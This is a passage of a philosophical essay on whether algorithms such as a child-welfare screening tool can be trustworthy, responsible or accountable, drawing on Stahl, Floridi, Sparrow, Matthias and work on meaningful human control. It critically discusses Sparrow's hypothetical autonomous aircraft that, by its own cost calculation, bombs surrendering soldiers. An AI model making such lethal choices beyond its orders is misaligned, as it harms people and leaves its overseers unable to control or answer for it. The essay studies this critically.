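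Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that engineers would have designed both the robot's ability to question its values and the standards it used to do so. Most childhoods are not designed this way, though the difference may be one of degree, since some parents also try hard to determine what their children will later find persuasive. Their argument is strongest for robots whose makers have fixed the values and left no way to revise them, and every scoring tool fits that description.

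A program's history also gives a hospital a reason for caution unrelated to blame. Suppose two triage programs have identical weights today. One was trained on doctors' judgements about who needed care. An insurer adjusted the other to reduce admissions and happened to arrive at the same weights. The programs will sort tomorrow's patients identically, but the hospital should expect their next updates to differ. Knowing whose purposes shaped a program is therefore useful even if only its present capacities determine whether it is autonomous.

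### Agency and fitness to decide

If the triage program meets Floridi and Sanders's criteria, it changes through experience and makes selections that nobody specified for each patient. The hospital staff therefore can't predict what it will do from its original instructions alone, and have to watch it. They can also trace a harm to the program, as an engineer traces a fault to a pump, and correct it or switch it off without first settling whether it has a mind.

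A triage program can meet all three criteria for agency (being interactive, autonomous and adaptive) and still sort patients badly. A program that sent 30 percent of urgent patients to the waiting queue could meet them as fully as one that sent 1 percent. A good triage method also doesn't have to be an agent. A printed chart of which symptoms to treat first meets none of the criteria, but in some hospitals it might produce better results than the software.

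Adaptability may even be a disadvantage. If doctors tested the chart last year and the same kinds of patients still come in, their results still apply. The program has revised itself every night since its test, so a good result from last year is evidence about an earlier version. The hospital could make the program easier to vouch for by freezing its weights and testing the frozen version, but the program would then no longer be an agent by Floridi and Sanders's criteria.

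## Responsibility in reduced forms

Several philosophers think that correcting a triage program or switching it off can amount to holding it responsible in a reduced sense. Whether it does depends on what people are trying to achieve when they hold someone responsible.

### What a wronged family wants

Suppose a neighbour in Allegheny County reports that two children, aged eight and ten, are often home alone. The screening tool gives the household a score of 19, the software preselects an investigation, and nobody overrides it. A caseworker interviews the children at school, inspects the house and finds nothing wrong. Months later, the parents learn that another man's jail bookings were added to the father's record when the county linked its databases. Without those bookings, the score would have been 11, and the software would have preselected dismissal. The father has lost $400 in wages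 during the investigation, and the parents have spent $600 on counselling for the younger child, who thought someone was going to take her away.

The family might want someone to admit that this was wrong and explain why it happened. They might also want their $1,000 back, and want the county to correct the record and its methods so that it doesn't happen again.

A person at fault can often offer an apology, an explanation, a change in behaviour and compensation. A driver who hits a parked car can apologise, explain that she was looking at her phone, put the phone away in future and pay for the damage. A machine might provide only one of these, and proposals for reduced responsibility differ mainly in which ones they keep.

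### Stahl's quasi-responsibility

In *Responsible computers?* (2006), Stahl treated responsibility as something people ascribe to one another for the social purpose of bringing about a better state of affairs. They usually do this through sanctions, which are mainly meant to deter.

On this view, the usual conditions of responsibility matter because they allow sanctions to work. A fine deters a driver from speeding only if she knows about it, can work out that it outweighs the time she would save, minds losing the money and is free to slow down. Stahl accepts that computers have no fear, intentions or freedom. But if these conditions are only a means to an end, people could ascribe responsibility to a computer without them wherever doing so would have good results.

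Stahl saw that this comes close to a fallacy, since the usefulness of holding computers responsible doesn't show that they are responsible. He therefore introduced the term "quasi-responsibility". Holding a system quasi-responsible means connecting it with an outcome in order to attach sanctions, without asking whether it meets the usual conditions for responsibility. He modelled the term on Paul Ricoeur's "quasi-agency", which Ricoeur applied to states and nations.

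Stahl's main example is the planning software of a large multinational company. It collects data, models markets and structures decisions, and its use can lead to job losses. So many people have worked on it that nobody can trace its behaviour to particular individuals. Stahl suggests attaching moral blame and financial liability to the system itself. A court could "sentence" it to death by forbidding anyone to use it.

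Stahl says these sanctions would eventually affect people, because a ban would hurt both the company's shareholders and the software's vendor. He argues against simply blaming people to begin with, because if a central military computer makes a mistake, the fault might lie with the government, the user, the programmer or the vendor, and perhaps none of them could have known what would happen. Quasi-responsibility would let an authority act without first settling who is at fault. He insists that it should not excuse anyone, and hopes it would also make it easier to hold people responsible.

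Acting before anyone has found the culprit is useful, but product recalls already allow this. A regulator can order a manufacturer to withdraw a car with faulty brakes without finding out which engineer was careless, and the recall doesn't treat the brakes as responsible. Banning the screening tool would likewise protect other families, but it wouldn't give these parents an explanation. Making the tool financially liable wouldn't help them either, unless someone had set aside money to pay claims against it.

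Stahl also lets the people involved decide what counts as socially useful. If only the county and its vendor have a say, they may decide that a tool that wrongly flags a few families is useful enough to keep. He doesn't specify whether the quasi-responsible thing is the hardware, the software or both. So if a court banned a screening tool and the county trained a new version on the same records, it would be hard to tell whether the county had obeyed.

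### Coeckelbergh's virtual responsibility

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, starts from how people judge one another. Jurors, for example, have to go by how a defendant behaved and how he comes across. Coeckelbergh argues that if appearances are good enough for judging humans, they are good enough for judging machines. People may therefore hold a robot responsible, in what he calls virtual responsibility, to the extent that it appears to be a free and rational moral agent, whatever is happening inside it. Unlike Floridi and Sanders, he keeps the human standard for moral agency but applies it to appearances.

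Virtual responsibility justifies only virtual blame and punishment. Designers could, for example, build a robot that looks unhappy when someone scolds it. Coeckelbergh thinks this might satisfy people's desire for revenge without hurting anyone, but he doubts it would benefit society and suspects it would make society less humane.

In 2009 he thought that no existing robot appeared to be a moral agent. Until one does, he says, people should blame the users and designers, who must then show that they were not responsible. On this view, the family should take their complaint to the county and the developers, because a score of 19 doesn't look like a moral agent.

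The answer is less clear for language models, which can write a fluent apology and a plausible account of their motives. If the county used one to present the same score to parents, the system might start to appear responsible even though the calculation had not changed. Coeckelbergh himself observes that designers choose the "mask" a machine wears. On his account, a company could make its product responsible by changing how it communicates, even if it treated people no better.

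The comparison with juries also has a weakness. Jurors take a defendant's tears as evidence of remorse, and they will give the tears less weight if they learn that he practised crying with an acting coach. Coeckelbergh could reply that the news about the coach is just another part of how the defendant appears. But the same would then be true of an engineer's report that the robot's sad face is a stored animation, and after many such reports the robot may no longer appear responsible.

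### Accountability without responsibility

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* treats programs as accountable only in a thin sense that leaves out blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Floridi and Sanders compared such programs to dogs. A dog may damage property or help a search-and-rescue team save a life. People don't generally hold the dog morally responsible, but they recognise it as the source of what happened, and they can correct or punish it. Similarly, people can modify or delete a program that behaves badly. Floridi and Sanders thought this would free people from having to find a human culprit in every case.

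Their advice makes sense right after an accident. If an infusion pump gives a patient an overdose, the hospital should take the pump out of use before asking who set it up. The advice may also protect junior staff. In the family's case, the easiest person to blame is the call screener who left the preselected option in place, although the mistake was in the data.

But when a dog bites a postman, people expect its owner to do more than send it to training classes. He also has to pay for the stitches and keep the dog on a lead, and the postman would not accept the training as a substitute for the money. The comparison with dogs therefore supports both correcting the screening tool and making its owner pay for the harm.

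Johnson objected that treating computers as moral agents draws attention away from the people who make and use them. Floridi and Sanders can reply that they don't deny that people have duties, and that their proposal is for cases where nobody can divide responsibility among those people. This reply is fair in principle, but investigators who have already dealt with the program may not look very hard for anyone else. Deleting the program would not reveal who at the county or its vendor chose a rule that treated two men as one, or who decided how thoroughly to test it.

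Critics also say that correcting a machine is only repair, and that an analyst who removes the incorrect bookings and tightens the matching rule is doing what a mechanic does to a misfiring engine. A defender could answer that people's dispositions need correcting too, as when a court sends a drunk driver on a course. The analyst also has a moral reason for the repair. The tool was running smoothly, and she changed it because it had treated a family unfairly.

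However, the analyst has the moral reason, not the tool. On the course, an instructor gives the driver reasons not to drink before driving. The driver can accept or dispute them, and he may come to regret what he did. The analyst doesn't give the tool reasons, and the tool couldn't regret anything. This difference hardly matters for preventing the next mistake, because a tested repair is more likely to prevent it than a sincere promise, but it does matter to parents who want whoever wronged them to understand the wrong.

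### Which kind of responsibility

The philosopher Daniel Tigard uses Shoemaker's division of responsibility into attributability, answerability and accountability to argue that people can hold machines responsible in some ways but not others. The division lets people examine one kind of responsibility at a time.

Attributability concerns an agent's character, so Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, think it doesn't apply to AI systems. A weaker version might apply. If a tool repeatedly gave high scores to poor families who had done nothing wrong, the county could say that such errors were typical of the tool. This would be a good reason to examine the tool's data, but it would not show that the tool was prejudiced in the way a snobbish official is.

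Answerability looks more promising, because some systems can produce explanations. Lima and colleagues distinguish transparent models, whose calculations a person can follow, from opaque ones, which need a further technique to explain a decision afterwards. Such an explanation might identify what change in the inputs would have led to a different result. The first Allegheny model was transparent, so an analyst could tell the parents how much the jail bookings had raised their score. That would be valuable, because the father would know at once that the bookings were not his.

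Suppose, though, that the bookings really were his and came from a protest he attended as a student. He might ask why the county should count them against him as a parent. Someone would have to balance fairness to him against the safety of children to answer that, and the model's weights reflect only that bookings helped predict the outcome in past cases. The analyst can identify what caused his score, but the father has to ask the people who chose the data for a justification.

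Explanations of opaque systems can be even less useful. Cynthia Rudin has criticised saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's result, because they do not show what the classifier did with those parts. Lima and colleagues also mention loan applicants who learn that they were refused for lack of collateral. The explanation may be true, but it does not help applicants who have no way of getting collateral.

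Accountability, which involves blame and sanction, is the kind of responsibility that critics most firmly deny to machines.

### Punishment and resentment

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody can hold a machine responsible because nobody can punish it. In his view, punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer, and a machine can't suffer. A county may be wise to delete its screening tool, but deleting the tool doesn't make it suffer.

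Stahl could reply that a sanction needs only to improve matters, and Coeckelbergh that the appearance of suffering is enough. Stahl would then be replacing punishment with prevention, which may be sensible but concedes Sparrow's point. Coeckelbergh would be offering the family a show of suffering, which is unlikely to make them feel better once they know it isn't real. Sparrow's objection succeeds against the idea that machines can be accountable in the full sense. It doesn't affect the other things the family wants, since an insurer can pay them $1,000 without suffering.

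P. F. Strawson's account of blame raises a different difficulty. He observed in 1962 that it may hurt just as much when someone steps on your hand by accident as when he does it out of contempt, but you resent him only for the contempt. Resentment is a response to the attitude another person shows toward you, and it belongs to the participant stance that Holton borrowed for his account of trust. People can also take what Strawson called the objective attitude and try to manage, treat or train someone instead of resenting him. Modifying or deleting a program involves only the objective attitude. The screening tool harmed the family, but it had no contempt for them and didn't fail to consider them in the way a careless official might.

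In experiments that Lima and colleagues cite, people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. This doesn't show that the systems deserve blame, because people also get angry at objects, such as printers, that don't deserve it.

T. M. Scanlon's account of blame doesn't depend on resentment, so it might seem easier for a machine to satisfy. For Scanlon, to blame someone is to judge that his reasons and attitudes fall short of what your relationship with him requires, and to change your view of the relationship accordingly. Lima and colleagues suggest that a system that appears to give reasons for its decisions may therefore appear blameworthy. But the parents' relationship was with the county, not the screening tool, and they may revise it by not asking for help the next time they need it.

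### Shielding the owners

The owners of a machine may benefit from blaming it. Alan Rubel and his colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from a morally suspect action by letting an algorithm make the decision. An official who tells the parents "the system flagged you" may be laundering agency even though the statement is true.

Lima and colleagues argue that explanations can make the problem worse. A system that appears to have reasons also appears to have made the decision itself, which draws attention away from its designers. Explanations can even shift responsibility onto the people subject to a decision. A rejected applicant who learns what would have changed the result may seem to have had control over it, although he learned this only afterwards and may have been unable to change anything.

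This is partly a prediction. The experiments show that people blame algorithms, but Lima and colleagues infer the effect of explanations from general theories of blame and studies of related questions. Blaming the tool also need not reduce the blame that anyone else deserves, just as two burglars can each be fully to blame for the same burglary.

Even so, organisations have a motive to treat blame as a fixed amount, and Stahl's statement that quasi-responsibility should not excuse people won't stop them. Lima and colleagues give two good reasons for keeping designers responsible. Designers often have the most money to compensate victims, and if they escape the cost of their mistakes, they may go on developing unsafe systems for profit. Anyone who adopts a reduced form of responsibility could guard against this by ruling that no sanction on a system reduces what its owner owes.

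### The comparison with corporations

Courts fine corporations and customers blame them, even though corporations don't feel anything either. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List extends his comparison of corporations and AI systems to responsibility, and tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like corporations, could bear responsibility themselves under certain conditions.

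If every kind of responsibility required a capacity to suffer, corporations could not be responsible for anything. Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Manuel Velasquez, whom Stahl cites, titled a paper *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do*. But most people think a company that knowingly sells contaminated baby milk is to blame as a company, and that dismissing one manager would not settle the matter. Three features of companies help make this view reasonable, and the screening tool has none of them by itself.

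The first is assets, since a company can pay the parents $1,000 but the tool owns nothing. The law could require the county to pay into a fund attached to the tool, which would compensate families without making them prove that anyone was careless. Such a fund would probably pay sooner than a lawsuit. It could also limit what families receive, just as the owners of a dangerous business may put it into a separate company with little money so that injured people can't claim against the owners' other property.

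Companies also have human members. A fine works because directors and shareholders dislike losing money and can change what the company does. They can also be ashamed of what it has done, and when the company apologises, some of them may mean it. Taking money from the tool's fund would not bother the tool, though it might bother the county officials who had to replace the money.

Finally, companies have procedures for giving reasons. They keep minutes and answer complaints, and a court can make their officers testify. If a customer makes a good objection, the board can change its policy because the objection is good. An analyst can extract the tool's calculation, but the tool can't consider whether the father's complaint about it is fair.

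The county could supply what is missing by giving the tool a fund, a complaints panel and staff with the power to change it, so that families could deal with it much as they deal with a company. These additions would form a small organisation around the tool, and that organisation could answer to families just as well if its staff used a paper checklist. For present scoring tools, the comparison with companies therefore supports holding the organisation responsible. It would give more support to holding a machine responsible if the machine could assess complaints and revise its own conduct because it found them justified.

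### What the family can demand

The table applies each proposal to the family with the wrong jail bookings. The last column lists what the family would still be waiting for if the county offered nothing else.

| Reduced form | What the family can demand | From whom | What the county still owes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-responsibility (Stahl) | A ban or limit on the tool, and money if someone has funded its liability | A court or regulator | An apology, reasons, a corrected record and usually the $1,000 |
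| Virtual responsibility (Coeckelbergh) | Nothing from a tool that shows only a number; a display of regret from one that seems human | The tool, if it seems human; otherwise its users and designers | An apology, reasons, a correction and the $1,000 |
| Accountability without responsibility (Floridi and Sanders) | Correction or deletion of the tool | Whoever maintains it | An apology, reasons and the $1,000 |
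| Answerability alone (Shoemaker's category, applied to machines) | An account of which records raised the score | Analysts who can read the model | An apology, a justification for using those records, a correction and the $1,000 |
| Liability on the corporate model | The $1,000 | The people who run the fund | An apology, reasons and a correction |

The county could combine several of these. An analyst could explain the score and correct the record, and the fund could pay the $1,000, without anyone being found careless. The apology is harder to arrange, because if the matching rule met the usual standards and the screener followed the procedure, the screener and the people who wrote the rule may sincerely believe they did nothing wrong. The county could still apologise as an organisation for relying on records it knew would sometimes be mistaken, but the parents may reasonably ask who made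 that decision.

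## Whether people can answer for an algorithm's decision

A county might reasonably give a decision to an algorithm that can't answer for it, as long as a person or organisation can. But some philosophers argue that when machines learn and choose for themselves, nobody can fairly be made to answer for what they do.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that people are responsible for machines because they control them. In his account, an operating manual passes that control from the maker to the user. It specifies how the device will behave, so the user can plan around it, and she accepts responsibility by switching it on. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

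A machine that learns during use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, at great expense. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but it couldn't have predicted this wait, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. A system that learns by trial and error will also make some errors however well its designers do their work. The argument goes roughly like this:

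1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it.
2. A machine that changes its own rules during use does some things that neither its makers nor its operators can predict or control.
3. The makers and operators are therefore not responsible for those things.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

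Matthias thought that society wouldn't give these machines up, and that assigning an expert to watch each one would often defeat the machine's purpose. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. A healthy patient who gets a false alarm may suffer badly, with no pathologist nearby to correct it.

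Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, defended the fourth step and applied the argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have put down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It hasn't malfunctioned. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead:

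- The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns, its choices may owe more to its experience than to their code. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because an officer who orders an artillery strike is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose its target. If the aircraft does, the officer would take the blame for a choice she didn't make.
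- The machine can't suffer, so on Sparrow's view nobody can punish it or hold it responsible.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He thinks respect for an enemy requires at least that someone accept responsibility for killing him, and that his relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. A weapon that typically kills without anyone being responsible violates this requirement, though a few accidents with no one to blame do not. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear the blame themselves.

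The argument is weakest at its third step. Someone who leaves a strange dog alone with a toddler can't predict whether it will bite, but she is responsible for taking the risk. If an officer arms a child, most people would also blame the officer for what the child then does. Matthias grants in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, though he calls this a different point. He is right that a statistic, such as 97 percent of lifts working almost perfectly, doesn't settle who is responsible for a failure, but it does let someone decide in advance whether the risk is acceptable, and she can answer for that decision.

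The argument applies poorly to the Allegheny tool, because its developers fitted its weights before the county used it. The tool more often raises what philosophers call the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this problem with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, contributing to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and inadequate investigation of earlier accidents. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame one person, since each failure alone might not have killed anyone. But many people could have acted differently, so the difficulty lay in dividing responsibility among them. In the family's case, the county would have to divide it among those who linked the databases, tested the matches and set the default.

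### Whether there is a gap at all

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts replies to responsibility gaps by whether they accept that the gaps exist and, if so, whether they treat them as a serious concern. Daniel Tigard rejects the gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's argument as follows. If responsibility for a harm leads back to a person, that person can answer for it. If it doesn't, and the machine isn't a fitting target of blame either, it is a mistake to demand that somebody be blamed, just as it would be if lightning killed a walker.

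Tigard's argument works well for blame, but people want more than blame. Danaher cites a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that distinguishes having nobody to blame from having nobody to explain the harm or pay for it. The report also describes two gaps that can arise before any accident, when nobody has a duty to prevent harm or when nobody tries to become the kind of person who takes responsibility. Even if everyone at the county acted reasonably and the family has nobody to blame, they have still lost $1,000 because of a tool the county chose to use, and they aren't wrong to ask for it back.

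Other replies say that people in authority already have enough control. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders have some control over whether autonomous weapons do harm, and that being in command can itself make a superior responsible. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* also uses the military chain of command to determine who is responsible. A county has a chain of command too, and its director can answer for an untested matching rule much as she would for untrained staff. The test in negligence law would be whether she took reasonable care, which doesn't require her to have foreseen this family's case.

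Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but thinks we needn't be too concerned about them. That seems right if they are rare and the losses are small. But if one in 500 of the county's general protective service referrals in 2017 had contained a wrongly matched record, that would have been about 23 households. An official who expects that many mistakes can't call each one bad luck, even if she doesn't know which families they will affect.

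### Accepting responsibility in advance

If nobody is responsible for a machine by default, someone could agree to be. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, by Champagne and Tonkens, proposes "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing would accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if she has no other causal connection to its actions.

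The proposal addresses Sparrow's worry about fairness, since an officer who freely accepted the blame can't easily complain about being blamed. This defense is weaker if she accepted only because her career depended on it. Signing also doesn't give her any understanding of the weapon, so she may have nothing to tell the dead soldiers' relatives except that she signed. The arrangement would be more useful if whoever signed also had the power to test the system and withdraw it.

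In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) spreads responsibility much more widely. He considers harms caused by actions that are harmless on their own. The first step is to identify the harm and the network of agents that caused it. Everyone in the network then becomes fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, unless they can show that they weren't involved. The network changes its behaviour, and the process repeats until the results are acceptable. Floridi took the idea partly from the way engineers train neural networks, where an error in the output leads to adjustments throughout the network, and partly from strict liability, the legal rule that makes people liable for some harms without proof of fault.

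Two Dutch cases show how responsibility might be assigned when several people are involved. In 1931, the Dutch Supreme Court considered a case in which a fourth boat moored beside three others where the law allowed only three. It held only the fourth boat's skipper responsible, because the other skippers would have found it much harder to move. In 1948, the court considered a case in which a third cyclist joined two who were riding side by side, when the law allowed only two. It held all three fully responsible, because any of them could easily have put things right.

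This contrast helps explain the case of the family with the wrong jail bookings. The screener caused the investigation in a sense, but she had no easy way to discover the mistake. The people who linked the databases could have tested a sample of matches, and the father could have spotted the error immediately if anyone had shown him the record. So the county could prevent more mistakes by checking its matches and letting parents see their records than by warning screeners to be careful.

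Holding people responsible for something they neither intended nor could have prevented seems unfair. Floridi accepts that it sometimes is, but says the system mainly aims at prevention, and that everyone should know the rule beforehand, as Dutch cyclists do. He also admits that objecting is harder for some people than for others. A successful executive can challenge her boss or resign more easily than a junior employee can. He suggests matching responsibility to each person's ability to avoid the harm, which is a more plausible standard for the screener than full responsibility. Floridi's rule might also make people too cautious. Careful cyclists, for example, might stop riding in pairs in case a reckless stranger joins them.

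### Danaher's case for keeping some gaps

Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. A doctor with two dying patients, aged 50 and 80, may have time to save only one. Danaher calls such a choice tragic because both patients have a claim to her help and she can't meet both. People can tell themselves there was no real conflict, make the choice and live with the guilt, or pass the choice and the guilt to someone else. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but Danaher says that to get this benefit, people have to accept that nobody is responsible for how the machine chose.

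Danaher says people should delegate a choice only to a reliable system that weighs the competing claims, and only after discussing openly whether the choice is really tragic. He adds that a social insurance fund could compensate anyone who suffers an unexpected harm. Ezio Di Nucci objects that managers who let a machine divide a hospital's budget are just as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the choice that follows isn't, as when two people agree to let an arbitrator settle a dispute.

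Danaher's argument is a much better case for having no one to blame than for having no one to explain the decision. Punishing the doctor for saving the younger patient would be cruel, but the older patient's family can ask why she did it without wanting her punished, and the hospital can give reasons without admitting guilt.

It also applies to only part of the screening tool's work. Choosing the score at which the software preselects an investigation may be a tragic choice, because a lower threshold means more needless investigations and a higher one means more missed abuse. But attaching a stranger's jail bookings to a father's record was simply a mistake. The tool also didn't spare the county's officials the tragic choice, because they still had to make it in advance when they set the threshold. Danaher considers a similar objection, that algorithms can make tragic trade-offs harder to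 ignore.

### Meaningful human control

Most governments that have discussed autonomous weapons want people to keep control of them. But a person may be present and control very little, for instance if her only task is to press a button whenever a light comes on. The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular because it excludes such cases, though it doesn't specify what counts as meaningful.

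In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to specify what makes human control over such systems meaningful. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of responsibility, on which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with agoraphobia may see every reason to go outside and help an injured neighbour, yet be unable to do it. He isn't responsible for staying indoors, because the process that keeps him there doesn't respond to reasons well enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and set two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

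Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons, in possible situations as well as actual ones. One image classifier that seemed excellent at telling wolves from huskies relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It failed to track the relevant facts because it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

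For the Allegheny tool, the relevant reason to investigate is that a child may be in danger. The tool measures that danger only indirectly, by predicting court-ordered removals. In the family's case, it didn't even track the father's own record. His score would have been 19 whether or not he had ever been to jail, as long as the stranger's bookings stayed in his file. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to the whole process, including the people in it. A screener hears the allegation and can notice that it doesn't match the score, and a supervisor can override the default. The process may therefore track danger better than the tool does.

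How well a system must track people's reasons is partly a moral question. Parents and child-protection staff may disagree about how to weigh privacy against safety, and tracking alone doesn't determine whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that a system can meet their conditions while pursuing a bad goal. For example, a county that wanted to harass poor families could have meaningful control over a tool that did so effectively.

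Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to be in a position to answer for it. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to decision-support software, quotes the condition, which requires "a proper moral understanding" from someone who designs or interacts with the system. That person need not have been in control when the harm occurred. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, a pilot has a duty to check before take-off whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, and the designers have a duty to make that check possible.

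Several people in Allegheny County might satisfy the tracing condition, though each knows only part of what matters. A screener knows the allegation but may not know how the databases were linked, while a developer understands the weights but may never speak to a family. The best candidate is a senior official who approved the tool after learning how often its records are wrong, and who has the power to change the tool. If no such official exists, the county fails the condition, even though people handle every referral.

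*Find the Gap* adds that people inside such systems rarely have roles in which the people they harm can call on them to answer for it. The official might understand the tool perfectly but never hear from the father. The county would then need to give him a way to reach her, such as a hearing where she or her deputy has to explain the decision and can correct the record.

### Whether human review works

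Governments and companies often respond to these worries by requiring a person to review what a system does. Sparrow accepted that requiring human approval of every attack would avoid his problem for a while. But he expected armies to abandon this requirement, because battles are getting too fast for people and enemies can cut the link between a weapon and its operator. He also pointed out that a fighter pilot who decides whether to fire may rely on icons that a computer has already marked as friend or foe. A caseworker who approves a suspension after reading only an agent's summary is in much the same position.

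People also find it hard to judge how far to rely on automation. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes*, which had an advanced tracking system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two nearby warships had identified the airliner correctly but didn't challenge the *Vincennes* because their captains assumed that it had better information. One of the Therac-25's operators made the opposite mistake. She had seen so many cryptic error messages that she ignored them and didn't notice that the machine was about to overdose a patient.

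The number of decisions that reviewers reverse doesn't show whether they are catching mistakes. Suppose an agent suspends 1,000 welfare payments, 50 of them wrongly, and two caseworkers each review all 1,000.

| | Wrong suspensions reversed | Correct suspensions reversed | Total reversals | Claimants still wrongly suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First caseworker | 20 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Second caseworker | 50 | 10 | 60 | 0 |

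An office that counted only reversals would give the same rating to a reviewer who reversed the system's mistakes and one who reversed as many of its correct decisions. For the same reason, although many high scores in Allegheny County didn't lead to an investigation, this doesn't show that staff rejected the right ones. To find out, researchers need cases in which they know the system was wrong.

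In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found such cases in Allegheny County itself, where a fault had caused the tool to display some incorrect scores. They reported that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. This is encouraging, and it probably helped that staff had their own information about each referral. But that information may not help the family with the wrong jail bookings. If a screener checks the official records and finds the same bookings there, the records will seem to confirm the score.

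Ben Green is more pessimistic. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies may then make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that its reviewers can do their job. The agency could get some of that evidence by mixing files with known mistakes into a reviewer's usual work to see whether the reviewer catches them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* similarly argues that adding a person doesn't guarantee effective supervision of systems that work at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities.

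A reviewer who can't catch mistakes may still take the blame for them. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Danaher cites her argument that this can happen to the users of self-driving systems, who typically have no say in how the systems work. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* suggests this happens partly because people want to punish somebody for a harm and may find a scapegoat if nobody deserves punishment.

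The call screener could be blamed for a decision she had little control over. If the county disciplines her for accepting the default, it will seem to have held someone responsible, but the matching rule will stay the same. A fair test of her responsibility is whether she had the time, information and authority to decide differently. If she didn't, whoever designed her job should answer for the failed review.

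### Who has had to answer in law

Courts and legislators usually look for an organisation to hold responsible, often without needing to find a guilty individual. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when a person explicitly consents. In that case, the organisation that controls the data must still let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

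An organisation might try to avoid the rule by saying that its software only advises. After a bank refused someone a loan on the basis of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, SCHUFA similarly argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency could therefore have to answer for the score, which makes sense because the bank may not know how the agency calculated it. The ruling doesn't apply in Pennsylvania, but by the same reasoning a county couldn't call a score mere advice if its staff nearly always followed it.

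In September 2026 California adopted a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone. Rules like this make an employer responsible for ensuring that a person really decides. They will achieve little if a manager can comply by signing every dismissal the software proposes, so they need a test of what the manager knew and could have changed.

In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for incorrect information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the website contradicted this, and the airline refused to pay, arguing that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it described as in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It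 found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal didn't have to decide why the chatbot made the mistake or which employee should have prevented it.

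## Whether meeting weaker criteria justifies handing over the decision

The tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake, but it didn't have to rule on whether an airline should let a chatbot advise bereaved customers. An organisation can be willing to answer for a system and still be wrong to use it. Someone might defend using it by arguing that the system is itself trustworthy or responsible in one of the weaker senses philosophers have proposed.

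### The argument from weaker criteria

Set out in full, the argument is short:

1. People may delegate high-stakes decisions to trustworthy, responsible agents.
2. This system is a trustworthy, responsible agent in a weaker sense.
3. People may therefore delegate high-stakes decisions to this system.

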